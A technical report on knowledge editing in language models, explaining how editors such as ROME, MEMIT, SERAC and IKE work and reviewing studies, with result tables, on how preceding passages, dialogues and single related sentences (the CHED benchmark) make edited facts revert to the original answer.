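# How preceding context and distractor passages undo edited facts in language models

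## What does it mean for earlier text to undo an edited fact?

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model says about one particular fact without retraining the whole model. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It learns facts during training, which adjusts the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the network. Some of those facts are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model for every correction costs too much, so since about 2020 researchers have built methods for changing a single fact. Such an edit usually holds when someone asks the model the question alone, but it often fails when other text comes before the question, and the model may then return to the answer it gave before the edit.

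Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, use the triple (Tim Cook, works for, Apple) and an edit that replaces Apple with Amazon. Apple is the original answer, o, and Amazon is the new answer, o*. False edits such as this one make better tests than true ones because the model initially rates "Amazon" as unlikely, so if it answers "Amazon" after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

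### How researchers test an edit

A model that answers "Amazon" after the exact sentence used for the edit may have learned only to repeat that sentence, so further checks are needed. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edited model should answer "baseball" to a reworded question about his sport, and it should still answer "basketball" for Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), success on the edit prompt is called reliability or efficacy, success on rewordings is called generality or paraphrase, and leaving similar subjects unchanged is called locality or specificity.

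Most of the numbers come from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced along with an editor, ROME. Each of its 21,919 records holds a false fact to install, two rewordings, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the neighbours are places such as the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. The edit passes when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one, P[o*] > P[o]; for the neighbours, the original answer should remain more probable. When ROME made one edit at a time, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) passed on the edit prompt in 100.0% of 7,500 records and on rewordings in 96.4%. It favoured the right answer for neighbouring subjects 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before any edit.

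Those figures, which make single edits look close to solved, come mostly from prompts with no preceding text. The early tests did include earlier text in a mild form, since some of the rewordings begin with an unrelated sentence. In one record, the edit changes the American football linebacker Percy Snow into a goaltender, and in one rewording the question about his position comes right after "It is found in the Indomalayan realm."

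### The kinds of editor

The simplest way to edit a fact is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new fact, usually in a small part of the network. It tends to change other facts too. In their tests of ROME, Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J (6 billion weights) installed every new answer, but the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model favoured the right answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting how far each weight could move raised that share to 78.6% but cut success on rewordings to 47.9%.

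Locate-then-edit methods, of which ROME and its successor MEMIT are the best known, identify the layers that seem to store a fact and directly compute a change to their weights. Editors such as MEND instead train a second network to predict the weight change. Other editors leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of one of them. If it does, a separate module answers the question; otherwise, the original model does. IKE, a form of in-context editing, states the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to answer accordingly.

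With no earlier text, nearly all of these methods can look perfect. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made single CounterFact edits to a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The edited model gave the new answer on 99.9% of the edit prompts with ROME and with MEMIT, 100.0% with SERAC and 99.7% with IKE, but only 55.6% with MEND.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into the weights

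Most of the experiments on earlier text use these two editors, so how they work matters for the rest of this report. GPT-2, Llama and the other models here are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token position separately.

To find where a fact comes from, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the subject with random noise, and then restored single internal states to see which ones recovered the right answer. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward part there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.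 ROME therefore edits the feed-forward part of a middle layer, at the subject's last token ("Cook" in "Tim Cook").

Inside that feed-forward part, one matrix turns the incoming signal into a key vector, and a second matrix, W, turns the key vector into a value vector, which the layer passes on. ROME treats W as a kind of lookup table in which keys identify subjects and values carry what the model has stored about them. An edit goes like this:

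1. Run text that ends in "Tim Cook" through the model and record the key vector at "Cook". Call it k*.
2. Search, by gradient descent, for a value vector v* that would make the model continue "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon" if the layer returned it at that position. A penalty keeps the continuations of "Tim Cook is a" close to what they were, so that the edit does not turn him into some other sort of thing.
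3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, with as little disturbance as possible to the pairs it already holds.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. When Ŵ is multiplied by k*, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly v*. This is guaranteed only for k*. If the same subject produces a somewhat different key in another sentence, the layer returns something other than v*, and how much the edit weakens depends on how far the key has moved.

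MEMIT extends the same idea to thousands of edits at once. ROME starts to degrade on GPT-J at around 32 sequential edits. MEMIT fits the new pairs and the old ones together by least squares, so it no longer guarantees that each new pair is stored exactly. It also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), each of which supplies part of the shift. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and, under the same probability rule, measured 98.9% success on the edit prompts and 88.6% on rewordings.

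Both methods already take some account of earlier text. The key in step 1 is an average over many short texts placed before the subject, and step 2 searches for a v* that works after these texts too. The model generates the texts at random. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix gives 20, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. Leaving them out lowered ROME's combined score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, while adding ten sequences of 50 tokens raised it only to 89.3. This is weak evidence against using longer texts, because the combined score averages results on the edit prompt, rewordings and neighbours. None of these tests puts a long passage before the prompt, so the score could hardly have measured a gain in robustness to one.

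Length is only part of the problem. Park and colleagues point out that MEMIT's texts begin with words like "The", "Therefore" or "You" and have little to do with the edited fact. They prepare the edit for some arbitrary words before "Tim Cook", but hardly at all for words about phones.

### When other text comes first

On the project page for ROME, Meng, Bau and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from saying words by rote, arguing that knowledge carries over from one context to another. Placing text before the question tests whether an edited fact carries over in the same way.

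Park and colleagues give an example in which a model is edited to place Tim Cook at Amazon instead of Apple. The edited model completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon", but it reverts to "Apple" when the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" precedes those words. The question doesn't mention Tim Cook, Apple or Amazon, and it doesn't contradict the edit, since somebody can be in charge of the iPhone while Tim Cook works for Amazon. "iPhone" drew the most attention of any word in the question, and a readout of the intermediate layers showed "Apple" gradually emerging in the later ones. The effect also appears on CHED, the benchmark from the same paper, where MEMIT's success after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls from 90.9% to 72.7% when a sentence about something linked to the original answer comes first.

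Earlier text undoes an edit only in the sense that it cancels the edit's effect on one output. The weights do not change when someone types a question about the iPhone, and without that question the model gives "Amazon" again. For this to happen, the original answer must still be available somewhere. With SERAC and IKE it plainly is, because they never touch the original weights. This is less obvious for ROME and MEMIT, but Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Keys to Robust Edits* that these editors add to the old association without replacing it, so the new value has to outweigh the old one. Their derivation assumes an edit that loses nothing already in the layer, which they concede no real edit achieves, but it still gives a good reason to expect that the original answer can come back.

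### What can stand in front of the question

A prefix is any text before the question or sentence that tests the edit. Prefixes differ in how closely they relate to the edited fact, and results for one kind may not hold for another.

Unrelated text is the furthest from the original answer. Yan and colleagues, for example, added random spans of 512 tokens from a collection of Wikipedia articles. Text about the subject is closer. Ma and colleagues used the subject's Wikipedia profile with the original answer removed. Text about entities linked to the original answer, like the question about the iPhone, is usually closer still. Park and colleagues find such entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and call them hop words. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one of their prefixes reads "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play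 among teams worldwide." The closest kind of text names the original answer, as in "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." This sentence is still consistent with the edit, since many professional athletes played another sport at school.

These kinds of text overlap. A profile of Tim Cook with every "Apple" removed would very probably still mention the iPhone, so a test that uses text about the subject often includes linked entities too. Ma and colleagues also ran a version that put a random other subject's profile before the relevant one, which mixes unrelated text with text about the subject.

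A prefix that contradicts the edit, or a user who challenges the model's answer, is a different test. If the prefix states that Tim Cook works for Apple, a model that then says "Apple" may just be using what it has read. Ma and colleagues tested challenges separately, as "raising doubts". One of their prompts only questions the new fact; the other objects to the model's output and suggests the original answer. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with single CounterFact edits, success under these prompts was 24.2% for MEMIT, 16.9% for ROME and 1.3% for IKE. IKE fell from 99.7%, but the drop reflects how readily the model yields to a user as much as it reflects the edit, since a model might yield in the same way on an unedited fact.

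### Success and reversion

The edit success rate is the share of test prompts on which the edited model gives the new answer, under a stated rule for what counts as giving it. The success rate with nothing before the prompt is the no-context baseline, and the harm from a prefix is the drop below that baseline. CounterFact's rule for success only compares the probabilities of the new and original answers. A stricter rule requires the new answer to be the model's single most probable continuation. Park and colleagues let the model write up to 50 tokens and count a success only if the new answer appears and the original answer does not.

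Reversion means that the edited model gives the original answer again, and the reversion rate is the share of outputs that contain it. An edit can fail without a reversion, so the reversion rate and the share of outputs that contain the new answer need not add up to 100%. Ma and colleagues report both rates. For ROME, again on the 7-billion-weight Llama model with no prefix, the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts 74.7% of the time and the original answer 2.2% of the time, so it gave neither in at least 23% of cases. The sum can also exceed 100%. When the prompt was a fill-in-the-blank sentence, IKE scored 97.8% on the new answer and 16.8% on the original one, so some outputs counted under both.

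An edited model's output can contain both answers. One model that Park and colleagues edited continues "In Colombia, they understand" with "English", the new answer, and then adds that the official language is Spanish. Their rule counts this as a failure, although a reader might find the sentence sensible.

Longer conversations show the same range of outcomes. Ma and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B-chat with MEMIT, one fact at a time, and had GPT-4 play a user who steered the conversation towards the edited fact through related topics without revealing the new answer. Human annotators found that in 38% of the 50 dialogues, the model first gave the new answer and later retracted it in favour of the original. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer without settling on either one.

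## What happens when a passage about the subject comes before the question?

People often paste in a page and then ask about it, so a question about Tim Cook is likely to follow an article about him. Ma and colleagues measured how such passages affect an edit in a study presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Another version of the paper is titled *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?* (2024). The researchers checked each output for both the new answer and the original one, so their tables report both the edit success rate and the reversion rate.

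### The experiment

Ma and colleagues edited the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights (7B and 13B below). Each run changed a single fact, so the results don't include any damage from accumulated edits. The facts came from 2,000 records of CounterFact and 2,000 of zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Each zsRE record has a question about a subject, the true answer, and an alternative that serves as the new answer.

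The comparison covers ROME, MEMIT, SERAC, MEND, IKE and KN, which looks for the individual units in the network that carry a fact and alters them. The results for the 7B model on CounterFact include all six editors. The zsRE results include four of them, and the 13B results include only ROME and MEMIT.

One of the edits changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary, a 200-volume work from Tehran University Press, from Persian to Russian. The bare prompt is "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is", and four kinds of text can come before it:

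- The subject's Wikipedia profile, roughly 300 words long, without the original answer. The dictionary's profile has a gap where "Persian" would be.
- The same profile, with the profile of a random other subject in front of it. The dictionary gets a passage on Manuel Roxas, a president of the Philippines.
- An invented dialogue about the subject, three to five exchanges long, with about 20 words from the user and 60 from the assistant in each exchange. Vicuna-33B, another language model, wrote the dialogues for CounterFact, and ChatGPT wrote those for zsRE.
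- The same dialogue with an unrelated clip at a random point. The clips come from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about practical tasks, and in the dictionary's case the user first asks for a cheap hotel with free parking.

The dictionary's profile still mentions Tehran and the scholar Ali-Akbar Dehkhoda, which suggests Persian without naming it, but nothing in the profile rules out Russian.

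The edited model then wrote its answer freely. Ma and colleagues removed spaces, punctuation and capitals, kept the first sentence, and counted a success if it contained the new answer. For reversion, they looked for the original answer but ignored anything after words such as "instead of" or "not", so "Russian, not Persian" would not count. The success rule is more lenient than the one Park and colleagues later used, because an output with both answers still counts as a success. It is stricter than comparing two probabilities, because the model has to produce the new answer itself.

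### ROME and MEMIT after a profile

The table gives the results for the 7B model on CounterFact, with the question in its original wording. The first number in each cell is the percentage of outputs with the new answer, and the second is the percentage with the original answer. Ma and colleagues report no reversion rate for the bare prompt.

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE | SERAC | MEND | KN |
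|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 / – | 99.9 / – | 99.7 / – | 100.0 / – | 55.6 / – | 2.3 / – |
| Subject's profile | 55.7 / 26.3 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 93.2 / 8.2 | 70.9 / 9.8 | 13.7 / 42.7 | 1.7 / 50.8 |
| Unrelated profile, then subject's | 51.7 / 20.8 | 79.9 / 12.0 | 98.3 / 5.0 | 42.2 / 13.9 | 12.4 / 42.3 | 1.8 / 50.2 |
| Dialogue about the subject | 56.7 / 20.0 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 93.6 / 7.4 | 69.8 / 9.5 | 14.0 / 40.4 | 1.8 / 47.5 |
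| Dialogue with unrelated clip | 58.1 / 18.0 | 80.5 / 8.3 | 93.4 / 6.7 | 48.8 / 11.2 | 14.5 / 39.6 | 2.2 / 47.8 |

ROME and MEMIT both score 99.9% on the bare prompt. When the subject's profile comes before the question, ROME drops 44 points and MEMIT drops 19. Dialogues lower the scores about as much as profiles do, so the effect does not depend on the text being an encyclopedia entry.

Ma and colleagues call these decreases relatively moderate compared with those caused by changing the question. After the same profile, ROME scored 24.7% on a fill-in-the-blank question and 21.3% when a pronoun replaced the subject's name. A user's doubts lowered accuracy even more, without any profile. "Moderate" is fair for MEMIT but understates the decrease for ROME, which failed on almost half of the facts it had installed.

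It isn't clear why MEMIT held up better. ROME changed only the fifth layer of the 7B model, while MEMIT spread each edit over layers 4 to 8, and an edit confined to one layer may be weakened more when the key at that layer changes. Results on the 13B model support this guess only weakly. After the profile, ROME scored 53.9% and MEMIT 55.9%, although MEMIT had started lower, at 85.8%.

A profile is also much longer than the short texts over which ROME and MEMIT average their keys. When Ma and colleagues added longer passages to the texts ROME uses, it recovered some of its lost performance.

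### How many of the failures were reversions?

ROME failed on 44.3% of prompts after the profile, and 26.3% of all its outputs contained the original answer. At least 18% of its outputs therefore contained neither the original nor the edited answer. The corresponding minimum for MEMIT is 4.3%, so most of its failures were reversions to the original answer, while a good share of ROME's were not.

KN almost never installed the new answer, so the KN column roughly shows how an unedited model would behave. The KN model gave the original answer to 32.8% of rewordings without a passage and to 50.8% of prompts after the profile. If this approximation is good, ROME's reversion rate of 26.3% should be read against a ceiling of around 50%, because Llama often fails to produce the original answer even without an edit. The profile would also seem to make the original answer easier to recall, in addition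 to weakening the edit. However, KN does alter weights, and an unedited Llama reading the same profiles would be a much better control.

Ma and colleagues interpret the rise in reversion as evidence that the original answers are "not erased but suppressed". With ROME, the reversion rate rose from 2.2% on rewordings without a passage to 26.3% after the profile, which is consistent with that interpretation. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a sparse mask that switches off a small set of weights and can be found by training on a few edits. The same mask also recovers original answers for facts it was not trained on, so the original facts are still encoded after editing and a fairly simple intervention can recover them. Masking weights is different from adding a passage, though, so this result does not settle whether a passage recovers the old answer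 in a similar way.

### What an unrelated profile adds

Putting another person's profile before the subject's only slightly changed the success rates of ROME and MEMIT. On the 7B model, ROME's rate fell from 55.7% to 51.7% and MEMIT's from 81.2% to 79.9%. On the 13B model, ROME's rate rose from 53.9% to 58.7%.

The effect on reversion was more consistent. On CounterFact, adding the unrelated text lowered the reversion rate in all eight comparisons, which covered two editors, two models and two formats (profile and dialogue). The differences ranged from about one to five and a half points. The extra text may dilute the hints in the subject's profile, but testing this would take a different design, because Ma and colleagues never tested the unrelated text without the related passage.

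### SERAC and IKE

The unrelated profile hurts SERAC more than any other editor. Its score fell from 100.0% to 70.9% after the subject's profile, and to 42.2% when the unrelated profile came first. The likely reason is its scope classifier, a version of DistilBERT, which passes the question to the unedited Llama when it finds no matching edit. The more unrelated text surrounds the question, the less the input resembles the examples the classifier was meant to match to an edit. Inputs that are too long lose their beginning, so the question remains, but the classifier still has to pick it out from the passage before it.

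Ma and colleagues therefore blame the classifier, and suggest that SERAC could match IKE if the classifier were perfect. They did not test this, and their results make it doubtful. If every miss came from passing the question to the unedited Llama, the original answer should appear often, as it did with KN. But after the two profiles, SERAC missed on 57.8% of prompts and gave the original answer on only 13.9%. Some of the misses may come from the separate model that answers questions within the edit's scope, which has only 160 million weights and also has to process a long passage.

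IKE was the most robust of the six. Its prompt contains the new fact and 16 worked demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the edit. It scored 93.2% when the subject's profile came first and 98.3% when the unrelated profile did. Comparisons with ROME are not quite even, because IKE's prompt always includes the new fact, whereas a deployed system would first have to work out which stored fact a question needs. Ma and colleagues raise a related concern, that the retrieved demonstrations may be poor when the edit is not known in advance.

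### A harder dataset and a larger model

The next table has the same layout. The 13B columns are for the larger model on CounterFact, and the zsRE columns are for the 7B model on zsRE.

| Text before the prompt | ROME, zsRE | ROME, 13B | MEMIT, zsRE | MEMIT, 13B | SERAC, zsRE | IKE, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 / – | 99.9 / – | 92.5 / – | 85.8 / – | 97.7 / – | 98.5 / – |
| Subject's profile | 20.9 / 19.7 | 53.9 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 12.3 | 55.9 / 20.8 | 78.0 / 6.3 | 93.9 / 4.9 |
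| Unrelated profile, then subject's | 20.1 / 18.0 | 58.7 / 21.8 | 33.5 / 13.0 | 55.4 / 19.0 | 20.5 / 2.5 | 73.5 / 10.3 |
| Dialogue about the subject | 15.1 / 0.8 | 54.2 / 26.0 | 31.0 / 1.6 | 51.8 / 17.2 | 70.5 / 4.7 | 92.0 / 4.2 |
| Dialogue with unrelated clip | 16.0 / 0.8 | 55.8 / 21.0 | 30.6 / 1.6 | 51.8 / 16.1 | 29.3 / 3.6 | 78.4 / 5.5 |

On zsRE, putting the subject's profile before the question cut ROME's success rate from 95.9% to 20.9%, a far larger drop than on CounterFact, and MEMIT's success rate fell by more than half. Reversion to the original answer explains little of this drop. After a dialogue, ROME gave the new answer 15.1% of the time and the original answer 0.8% of the time, so at least 84% of its outputs contained neither.

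Part of the explanation may be that the unedited model often did not know zsRE's original answers. This can't fully explain the result, because the same facts produced a 19.7% reversion rate after a profile. The dialogue format probably matters too. A chat model that has just read several friendly exchanges may continue in that style, and its first sentence, the only one that counts, may not name any answer. Different authors also wrote the dialogues for the two datasets, so differences between the zsRE and CounterFact dialogue rows could come from the writing as well as the facts.

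The unrelated profile slightly helped IKE on CounterFact, but on zsRE it lowered IKE's score from 93.9% to 73.5%. There is no obvious reason why the same kind of padding would help on one dataset and hurt on the other, so the 98.3% in the earlier table may be an oddity.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning do better?

Ma and colleagues also tried two forms of fine-tuning on the 7B model, using 1,000 CounterFact records and 25 training steps on layer 21. FT-M trains the model to complete the sentence with the new answer, much as in ordinary training. It scored 100.0% on the bare prompt and 90.6% after the subject's profile, with 11.4% reversion. These results are better than MEMIT's, although MEMIT's figures come from twice as many records. FT-L, which uses a training objective from the ROME experiments, scored 55.9% on the bare prompt and, oddly, did better after a long related passage.

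They infer from this that training a model to generate the new answer makes edits more robust. That may be right, but these fine-tuning results do not include a check on neighbouring subjects. In the ROME paper's tests, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J damaged most of the facts about such subjects. A model that answers "Russian" too readily will also do so after a 300-word profile, so it would look robust in this test.

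### Facts that really changed

All of the CounterFact edits are false. Ma and colleagues tested whether true updates hold up better, using GPT-J and MQuAKE-T, a set of facts whose Wikidata entries changed between April 2021 and April 2023. GPT-J was trained before 2023.

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / – | 100 / – | 94.8 / – |
| Related passage | 84.4 / 6.3 | 80.2 / 10.4 | 96.9 / 2.1 |

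ROME lost about 16 points on these true updates, compared with 44 on CounterFact and 75 on zsRE. MEMIT lost 20, which is less than on zsRE but about the same as on CounterFact with the 7B model. So true updates held up clearly better only for ROME, and that may be because this test used a different model, GPT-J. The sample also looks small. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a set of 96 facts, and if that is the size, the gap between ROME and MEMIT after the passage is four facts.

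True updates could plausibly last longer because the model may already associate the subject with the new answer. A new officeholder, for instance, was usually a public figure before taking the post, whereas the model has no reason to associate a Persian dictionary with Russian. Testing this explanation would require making true and false edits to the same subjects in the same model.

### When the passage is a conversation

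The synthetic dialogues are fixed texts that the model did not write. The model wrote its own replies in 50 conversations where Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 question it for up to five turns, and it returned to the original answer in 38% of them. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When GPT-4 asked about Dawkins's profession, the model correctly answered that he is a biologist, but then gave confused answers about who wrote the book. The related fact in this case was about Dawkins, the new answer, rather than the original author.

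Obvious hallucinations were even more common. Annotators found them in 78% of the conversations, and in 16% the model described a real subject as fictional. In one case, it listed China among the countries that border the United Kingdom.

The 38% is hard to compare with the reversion rates in the tables because GPT-4 was told which fact the edit had changed and instructed to look for confusion. The example in those instructions ends with the tester asking whether Michael Jordan was a basketball player or a baseball player, which gives the model the original answer. Ma and colleagues show an unedited model keeping the true answer in one such conversation, but they don't report how often unedited models change their answers. Some of the reversions may therefore have happened because a chat model changed its answer when the user persisted.

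### Well-known subjects

Most questions in the editing benchmarks CounterFact and zsRE are about obscure subjects. Ma and colleagues found that many of these subjects had between 100 and 1,000 monthly Wikipedia views, while those in two ordinary question-answering datasets more often had 10,000 to 100,000. They then sorted the CounterFact facts by the subject's page views, by how many links the subject has in Wikidata, and by the number of two-step paths between subject and answer.

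Edits to the more popular facts still did well on the bare prompt, with a slight decline. On rewordings they scored well below the average, by about 14 points for ROME when sorted by page views and 21 when sorted by links, and by 11 and 13 points for MEMIT. The number of paths mattered less for both editors. These tests used only the benchmark's rewordings, not the 300-word profiles. Still, profiles of better-known people tend to mention more related things, so the tables above could well understate what happens with the subjects people actually ask about.

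### What later work confirmed and changed

Park and colleagues found the same weakness with a different test, which used a single sentence about an entity linked to the fact. They also tested many more edits at once than Ma and colleagues, who tried at most 100 MEMIT edits together. Ma and colleagues report that more edits lowered performance overall and that rewording the question hurt more than related passages did. They add that smaller trials on GPT-J, Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM-6B gave results in line with those on Llama.

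Newer editors seem to lose fewer of the edited facts. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editor of the same name and reports that it consistently outperformed MEMIT's successors, such as AlphaEdit, on the benchmark from Park and colleagues. That benchmark uses only a one-sentence prefix, which is a much easier test than a 300-word profile, so the gain may not carry over to longer passages.

Researchers have also reused the original test, but mainly the part in which a user doubts the answer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measures robustness to context with the two challenge prompts from Ma and colleagues, one of which includes text where the model apologises for its mistake. Neither prompt contains a passage about the subject, so the results do not bear on the profile experiments.

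## How does the CHED benchmark test edits, and what did it find?

If an edit fails after a 300-word profile, it is hard to tell which of the profile's dozens of clues to the original answer caused the failure. Park and colleagues built the Contextual Hop Editing Dataset (CHED), published in Findings of ACL in 2025, to test such clues separately. Each test puts one sentence of at most 20 words before the edit prompt. The sentence contains one chosen word related to the subject, the original answer or the new answer, so the three kinds of word can be compared for the same edit.

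### From Wikidata links to sentences

Park and colleagues started with the 21,919 records of CounterFact. For each record, they looked up the subject, the original answer and the new answer in Wikidata and collected every entity linked to any of the three, whatever the relation. These entities are the hop words, each one link, or hop, away. Michael Jordan's hop words include Magic Johnson, and basketball's include FIBA, the sport's international federation.

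The search returned 13,208,725 hop words. CHED excludes those that already appeared in the record's own triple and those that consisted only of symbols, addresses or numbers. It also excludes 137 records that had no hop words. This leaves 21,782 triples with 4,346,604 hop words, about 200 per triple.

Only 117,894 of those 4.3 million entries are distinct, and at least half of the distinct entries occur just once. The very common entries have little to do with any one fact. "United States of America" occurs 22,407 times and "English" 10,664 times. The most common entry is a Russian encyclopedia, the Brockhaus and Efron Encyclopedic Dictionary, which occurs more than 32,000 times, apparently because Wikidata records which reference works cover an entity.

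For each of the three entities in a triple, Park and colleagues took the ten hop words that occur least often in the whole collection and kept the five closest in meaning to the entity. They measured closeness with BERT, an older language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions, which gives them a high cosine similarity. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote one sentence for each hop word. The instructions required each sentence to lead naturally into the edit prompt, contain the hop word once, run to no more than 20 words, and avoid clichés, the subject and both answers. A check afterwards enforced the rules about words, except where the hop word itself contains an answer, as "WikiProject Football" does when the new answer is "football".

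CHED contains 314,385 hop-word prefixes: 97,910 for subjects, 108,303 for original answers and 108,172 for new answers. They average about 14 tokens. Subjects have fewer because some have few links in Wikidata. Only 17,055 of the 21,782 triples have all five subject prefixes, while 21,419 have all five for the original answer. Another 326,730 prefixes name the subject, the original answer or the new answer, with five of each per triple, so a complete record has thirty prefixes.

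### One edit with six kinds of prefix

One record changes "Michael Jordan is a professional" from "basketball" to "soccer". The table gives one prefix of each kind.

| Built on | Word | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Michael Jordan | Michael Jordan is often regarded as the greatest player in sports history. |
| Original answer | basketball | He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent. |
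| New answer | soccer | Many athletes transition from soccer to other sports when they retire. |
| Subject's hop word | Magic Johnson | Magic Johnson's impact on the game revolutionized how point guards play today. |
| Original answer's hop word | FIBA | FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide. |
| New answer's hop word | football | The football league has been a cornerstone of local entertainment for decades. |

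None of these sentences contradicts the edit. The categories describe how Wikidata connects the words, but a sentence can bring something else to mind. The one about Magic Johnson is classed as being about the subject, but it suggests basketball at least as strongly as the one about FIBA. Since "football" means soccer in most countries, the last prefix nearly gives away the new answer.

In other records, the context sentence contains the hop word but loses its connection to the fact. One edit moves the founding of the metal band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia, and Birmingham's hop words include Yvonne Mosquito, a politician there. GPT-4o mini wrote that she appeared in documentaries about tropical diseases. In another record, "Usui", a word that Wikidata links to Bangladesh, appears in a sentence about a Japanese healing practice.

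Most of the effect seems to come from the hop word itself, not the sentence around it. Park and colleagues repeated the test with only the hop word in place of the sentence, using MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Success after the original answer's hop words was 73.2% with the word alone and 72.7% with the full sentence. The two versions also differed by no more than half a point for the subject's and the new answer's hop words.

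### Why the benchmark uses rare words

A rare word like "FIBA" suggests basketball, whereas a common word like "English" doesn't suggest any particular fact. To test whether this difference affects edits, Park and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then compared prefixes built on each entity's five rarest hop words with those built on its five most common. With no prefix, the edits succeeded 90.9% of the time.

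| Hop words used | Subject's | Original answer's | New answer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rarest | 82.2 | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| Five most common | 83.7 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Word rarity made a large difference only for the original answer's hop words, where rare words lowered the edit's score by 18.2 points and common words by 2.9. For the subject's hop words, the difference between rare and common words was only 1.5 points.

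However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of rarity. The scores in the first row exactly match those Park and colleagues report for the finished benchmark, where they chose words for similarity as well as rarity. The first row is probably the same run, in which case it reflects both similarity and rarity.

The CHED paper also compares six ways of choosing the words, on 5,000 samples, and the differences are much smaller. With prefixes built from the original answer's hop words, edits succeeded 69.1% of the time using the adopted method, 69.2% using only the rarest words, 70.3% using only the most similar words, and 71.7% using five random words. The adopted method therefore lowers success by only 2.6 points compared with random selection. The most common words do notably little harm. The benchmark's results evidently don't depend on a few unusual words, and almost any word linked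 to the original answer will do unless it is very general.

### The main results

For the main test, Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits with each method and scored the results by their 50-token rule, which fails any output that contains the original answer. They compared five existing editors, three of them relatives of MEMIT:

- PMET works out separate targets for the attention and feed-forward parts but changes only the feed-forward weights.
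- JEEP edits early and late layers together.
- EMMET edits many facts at once but, like ROME and unlike MEMIT, requires each new key to return exactly its new value.

The fifth is FT-M, the fine-tuning method that Ma and colleagues also tried. The tables also include the unedited model as a rough lower bound. All figures are percentages, and "hop" marks the prefixes that use hop words instead of the name.

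On Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Editor | No prefix | Subject | Original answer | New answer | Subject hop | Original hop | New hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 40.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 86.4 | 46.4 | 93.6 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 67.8 | 36.0 | 85.2 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 76.3 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 56.0 | 72.1 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 93.5 | 78.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 93.4 |
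| FT-M | 73.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of about the same size from the French company Mistral:

| Editor | No prefix | Subject | Original answer | New answer | Subject hop | Original hop | New hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.7 |
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 81.6 |
| PMET | 81.6 | 67.6 | 41.5 | 76.3 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
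| JEEP | 73.7 | 48.7 | 21.2 | 64.7 | 42.1 | 35.1 | 56.1 |
| EMMET | 83.1 | 79.6 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| FT-M | 55.3 | 44.3 | 36.6 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 40.9 |

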